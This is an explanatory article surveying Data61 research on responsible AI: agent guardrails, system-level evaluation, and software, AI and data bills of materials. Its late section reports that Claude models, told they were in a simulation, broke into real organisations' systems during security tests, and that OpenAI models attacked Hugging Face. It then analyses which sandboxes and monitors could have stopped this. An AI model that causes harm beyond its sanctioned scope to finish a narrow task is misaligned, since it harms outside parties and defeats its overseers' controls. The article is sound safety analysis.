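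Gecko needs only a description of each tool. It checks the agent's call against fixed rules, and a language model checks for subtler errors, such as a company's name where the tool requires its stock ticker. The model then generates a plausible response, updates a written record of the situation, and compares that record with a checklist for the task. If something is missing, the agent gets feedback and tries again, up to three times in the main tests. The agent then uses a successful plan as guidance when it calls the real tools.

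The written record matters because the effect of a call often depends on earlier ones. Whether `next()` is safe depends on how many items the program has already taken, which documentation can't tell you. In one of the team's examples, an agent has to put a file in a `temp` folder inside a `document` folder, but first creates `temp` in the wrong place. Every call is valid, but the record shows that the task isn't complete.

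Zhang and colleagues tested this method on the benchmarks BFCLv3, which covers a wide range of tool calls, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

| Model | BFCLv3 alone | BFCLv3 with Gecko | τ²-bench alone | τ²-bench with Gecko |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 84.6% | 54.2% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 81.1% | 85.5% | 87.9% |

Every model they tested improved, but stronger models gained less on τ²-bench. BFCLv3 scores measure ability imperfectly, since GPT-4o outscores the much newer GPT-5.5. For single-step tasks, a call counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer.

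The team then removed parts of Gecko to see which mattered. On BFCLv3 tasks with several rounds, GPT-4o scored 61% alone and 72% with the full system. Its score fell only to 70.5% without the checks for badly formed individual calls, but to 61.5% without the feedback on whether the plan for the whole task had worked.

With this extra practice, GPT-5-mini improved from 57% to 65% on the airline tasks but used about three times as much text. Gecko also can't supply facts that exist only in a real database, such as which flights have seats, so for τ²-bench the researchers let the agent read the benchmark's actual records during practice and simulated only the actions that would change them.

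## Building responsible AI through software engineering

Gecko lets an agent practise its API calls safely. But an agent can make every call correctly and still leak personal data or treat people unfairly. Since 2022, Xing and his colleagues at Data61 have written a series of papers on how to prevent such harms. They argue that because the AI model is only one part of a system, developers have to turn ethical principles into engineering practice across the whole system and throughout its life.

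### The 2022 roadmap

By 2022, governments, companies and research institutes had issued nearly a hundred sets of ethical principles for AI, but these gave developers little practical guidance. Researchers working on algorithms had concentrated on the few principles they could define mathematically, such as privacy and fairness. Lu, Zhu and colleagues at Data61 had interviewed 21 scientists and engineers about the problem for *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2021). Xing was the last of five authors on the next study, *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), but was not an author of the 2021 study.

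For the roadmap, the team reviewed 159 studies that offered concrete solutions and left out those with only a high-level framework. They grouped the solutions into governance (such as independent audits and ethics committees), the development process, and the design of the system.

If a bank wanted a fair system for assessing loan applications, developers following the roadmap would write a measurable fairness requirement for the training data and a bias test with a clear pass mark. An employee might approve each final decision. The bank would release the system to a small group of customers first and keep checking its decisions, alerting the developers if a fairness measure crossed a set limit. Lu and colleagues say existing monitoring mostly covers a model's outputs, such as prediction accuracy, and neglects whether the system behaves responsibly in real situations.

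The roadmap also describes design patterns, which are reusable solutions to common problems. A kill switch shuts down the AI component immediately. An "ethical sandbox" runs it in isolation, and an "ethical black box" records what the system did so that investigators can find out who was responsible. The team also lists drawbacks. For example, a sandbox slows the system down and is difficult to use when a risk is hard to quantify.

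### A template for agents

The group then turned to foundation models, the large, broadly trained models on which people build many applications. In *Towards Responsible Generative AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proposed a reference architecture for agents, a reusable template that specifies the components and how they connect. They based it on 57 studies and their experience designing two systems, including an agent for scientific discovery. Xing was the fourth of six authors.

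Suppose an employee asks an agent to book a hotel for a conference and includes a passport number in the message. In the template, the request goes through these stages:

1. Understanding the goal. The agent works out what the employee wants, either from the message alone or also from context such as recent clicks and notes. Once the employee confirms the goal, the agent writes a prompt for the model. An input guardrail, which is a check on what reaches the model, removes the passport number.
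2. Using memory. Short-term memory holds the current task, and long-term memory holds past events and knowledge. The agent might retrieve the company's travel policy. Another guardrail checks the retrieved material and could block a colleague's private records.
3. Planning. The model produces one series of steps or compares several. It can review the plan itself, ask another model to do so, or ask a person. Intermediate guardrails check each step, for example by requiring approval before a payment.
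4. Choosing a tool. The agent searches a registry for a booking service. It can also look up the service's bill of materials, a record of where its parts came from, and refuse to use it if the origin is doubtful.
5. Acting. The agent calls the service. An execution guardrail compares the call with lists of permitted and prohibited actions, so it could allow a new reservation but block the cancellation of someone else's.
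6. Answering. An output guardrail checks the reply and can change or withhold it. An "explainer" gives the reasons for the choice, although Lu and colleagues warn that such explanations are hard to verify.

A continuous risk assessor also monitors measures of risk, and a black box recorder stores the inputs, outputs and intermediate data of every component. If the agent books the wrong hotel, the record can help show whether the fault lay with the model, the booking service or a guardrail. This matters because the agent's owner, the model's provider and the tool's provider may share responsibility.

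The team evaluated the template by comparing it with two existing agents. MetaGPT uses several agents that play different roles in a software team, while HuggingGPT uses a language model to choose other AI models for a task. The team matched the parts of both agents to components in the template and concluded that the template was complete and usable.

That is weak evidence, because it shows only that the template can describe two existing agents. The team didn't build an agent from it or measure whether the safeguards prevented harm. The two agents also matched the template least completely on safeguards. In the detailed comparison, MetaGPT has guardrails but no black box recorder, and HuggingGPT has a recorder but no guardrails. Neither has an entry for a continuous risk assessor or a registry of bills of materials.

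### Evaluating the whole system

Xing was the last of four authors on *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). The paper distinguishes evaluating a model from evaluating the system that contains it. For a self-parking car, a model evaluation might measure how reliably the software recognises a pillar. A system evaluation would also cover whether the car steers accurately and stops before it hits the pillar, which reliable recognition doesn't guarantee.

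For general-purpose AI, the system includes the tools the model can use, its guardrails and its users. A language model is riskier if it can make payments than if it can only answer questions, so testing the model alone could miss the danger. The framework therefore gives evaluation duties to every organisation involved, including the company that deploys someone else's model.

Xia, Zhu and colleagues also tried to settle differences in vocabulary. They define "validation" as confirming that a model or system meets its users' needs. AI researchers usually use the word more narrowly, to mean checking a newly trained model on a separate set of data.

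The framework is conceptual, and the team didn't test it on a real product. They called testing the connections between AI and ordinary software critical but left out how to do it, which is a large gap in a framework for whole systems. The general idea wasn't unique to Data61. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), a review of tools for developers, also calls for a shift from evaluating models to evaluating systems.

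*Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) sets out an evaluation-driven process for developing agents based on large language models (LLMs). Xing was the fourth of six authors. The team reviewed 134 academic sources and found that 125 (93%) evaluated agents only before deployment. Only 39 reported using the results to improve the design. Among 27 industry sources, 15 covered continuous or post-deployment evaluation, and 22 used the results for improvement. But the industry sources were tools, frameworks and platforms, so they show more about what developers could use than what companies did.

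Their four-step process is to plan the evaluation, write test cases, test the agent before and after release, and use the results to improve it. They tried it on an assistant for Australian tax professionals. The main risks included misleading advice and leaks of financial data. Tax professionals and representatives of the tax office helped prepare the tests, which covered both the documents the assistant retrieved and the advice it gave. The team found that the assistant repeated searches and gave irrelevant citations, so they changed its workflow to reduce both problems.

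They give no figures for how much the assistant improved. Their work on the project also ended before full deployment, so they could try the monitoring tools only in a simulated environment. The case study therefore shares the limitation they had found in 93% of the academic literature.

This supports a broader objection to the group's work, that researchers seldom test such templates in deployment. The best reply is that many of the individual patterns come from products already in use. For example, the 2022 roadmap cites Tesla's Autopilot for letting users switch the AI on and off, and Amazon's SageMaker for continuous monitoring. These examples show that companies can build the parts, but not that a system with all of them causes less harm. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't extensively validated their findings across different fields.

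There is better evidence that the problem exists. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) found that developers still lacked practical frameworks and weren't sufficiently applying ethical guidelines. This supports the group's diagnosis but also suggests that three years of published templates hadn't solved the problem.

### Bills of materials

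Accountability also depends on knowing what a system contains. A software bill of materials lists a program's components and how they depend on one another. A company can use the list to check whether a flaw discovered in a component affects its products. In 2021, after attackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, the US government ordered its suppliers to provide these lists.

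In *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* (2023), Xia, Bi, Xing and two colleagues studied how people used software bills of materials in practice. They interviewed 17 practitioners from 13 organisations, drew 26 statements from the interviews, and surveyed 65 other people from 15 countries on whether they agreed.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency is the biggest benefit | 90.8% | 1.5% |
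| Components from third parties don't come with a bill of materials | 83.1% | 13.8% |
| There are very few tools for using the lists | 75.4% | 12.3% |
| Users can't check the accuracy of lists made by existing tools | 69.2% | 18.5% |
| Attackers can take advantage of the information | 63.1% | 20.0% |
| Producers don't always make a new list when the software changes | 53.8% | 35.4% |
| AI software needs a different kind of list | 47.7% | 24.6% |

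Most respondents saw the value of the lists, but many doubted that they were available, current or correct. One interviewee described how an engineer might alter a list at the last minute because the customer would otherwise reject the product.

The sample was small. The team also excluded people unfamiliar with the subject, so the respondents were probably more favourable than software developers in general. A similar study, *BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders* (2023), included eight interviews and 150 survey responses, but only 84 of the responses came from people familiar with these lists.

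Companies may also be unwilling to reveal every component. *Trust in Software Supply Chains* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to share only part of a component list. Xing was the fifth of six authors. An oversight body approves software vendors, who issue signed digital certificates for their lists. A blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, stores information for checking the certificates, while the full lists stay with the vendors. A vendor could prove that its product doesn't contain a faulty component without revealing the others.

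The team built a prototype and tested it on a simulated blockchain. Confirming a transaction took 13.7 seconds on average, but they had set the blockchain to add new records only every 12 seconds, so this figure is a poor measure of their software's speed. They acknowledge that the system could have scaling problems in real use and that companies might not want to adopt a blockchain.

Protecting a list from tampering also doesn't make it correct. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2024) notes that two other security tools can show that nobody has changed a list, but not that it matches the software. The same applies to a blockchain. The oversight body in the proposal can punish a vendor for a false list, but only after someone discovers the error.

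In the same paper, Xia and colleagues extend the idea to an AI bill of materials, which would also list the models, their training and test data, and known risks and restrictions, such as a ban on military use. Because some models change as they learn from new data, the record would need a new entry for each version. The team tested the prototype only with lists for ordinary software. Researchers were still working on the idea two years later, when *TAIBOM* (2025) noted continuing concerns about how detailed even ordinary software lists should be.

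*Blockchain-Enabled Accountability in Data Supply Chain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a bill of materials for data. The bill records where a dataset came from, its licence, each change to it and who made the change, while the data itself stays with its owner. The concept came from *Towards Traceability in Data Ecosystems using a Bill of Materials Model* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2019). Xing was the sixth of the 2024 paper's seven authors, and CSIRO names him as leader of its project on the subject.

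They illustrate this with a hypothetical research project in which an outside researcher finds that a published dataset uses zero where a value is missing. The institute can then trace the dataset's history, correct the error, notify the original supplier and record the new version.

The team's prototype could retrieve about 27 records a second, but the rate for creating them fell from 6.5 a second to about one. Licences and long histories make the records large, and each block on the blockchain has limited space. Creating about one record a second may be fast enough for a research institute that adds datasets occasionally, but probably not for a company that changes its data constantly.

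### A hard case: a test that reached real systems

On 30 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. It described the cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September. An outside partner had built the tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

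The Data61 papers came out before these incidents, so the table is an analysis of how the papers' safeguards might apply, not one of their findings.

| Safeguard | How it could help | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Keeps the model away from real systems | A correctly configured boundary |
| Input and output guardrails | Block harmful requests or replies | Rules that can separate an authorised test from a real attack |
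| Execution guardrail | Blocks calls to targets outside the test | An accurate list of targets, enforced outside the test environment |
| Intermediate guardrail | Stops the agent when it finds signs of a real system | A check that doesn't assume the simulation is real |
| Continuous risk assessor | Raises an alarm about outside connections | A risk measure that includes network access |
| Kill switch | Stops the model immediately | Someone, or another system, that notices in time |
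| Black box recorder | Preserves evidence of what happened | Someone to examine the records |

A sandbox, the obvious safeguard, depends on the boundary that failed. The 2022 roadmap includes a sandbox, but the 2023 template for agents mentions neither a sandbox nor network isolation. Guardrails that block hacking in general wouldn't suit these tests, because hacking was the task. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which it calls standard practice for such tests.

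An execution guardrail looks more promising if it checks the target as well as the action. A list of approved network addresses could have blocked an attack on an outside company even with the internet connected. But the check would have to run separately from the test environment, or the same configuration error might disable both.

Records helped only after the incidents, and a recorder can hold evidence for months before anyone notices it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, which happened in January but was discovered only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

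The distinction between evaluating a model and evaluating a system also helps here. If the developers had treated the test environment as part of the system, they could have tried to reach the internet from inside it before starting the model. The Data61 papers don't specify this check, but it follows from their argument for including tool access in the evaluation.

Better engineering around the model would not have solved the whole problem. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (2026), the company responded with real-time monitoring, stronger sandboxes and stricter controls on training. The monitoring and sandboxes resemble proposals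 in the roadmap.

### Xing's position on AI risk

The Data61 papers present Xing's position on AI risk only jointly with his co-authors. They support safeguards across the whole system, continued testing after release and clear responsibility for failures. They don't show which of these he considers most important or how likely he thinks a serious accident is. His CSIRO profile doesn't discuss AI risk.

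Xing's co-author Liming Zhu argues in CSIRO's *The decades-old 'AI alignment problem' has finally become a reality* (2026) that adding more rules won't be enough, because developers can't predict every route that a capable agent might find. He also says guardrails can block legitimate work. After OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with AI models, but their guardrails blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Zhu asks how much judgement developers should build into a model, how much should come from a separate supervisory system, and who should control that system.
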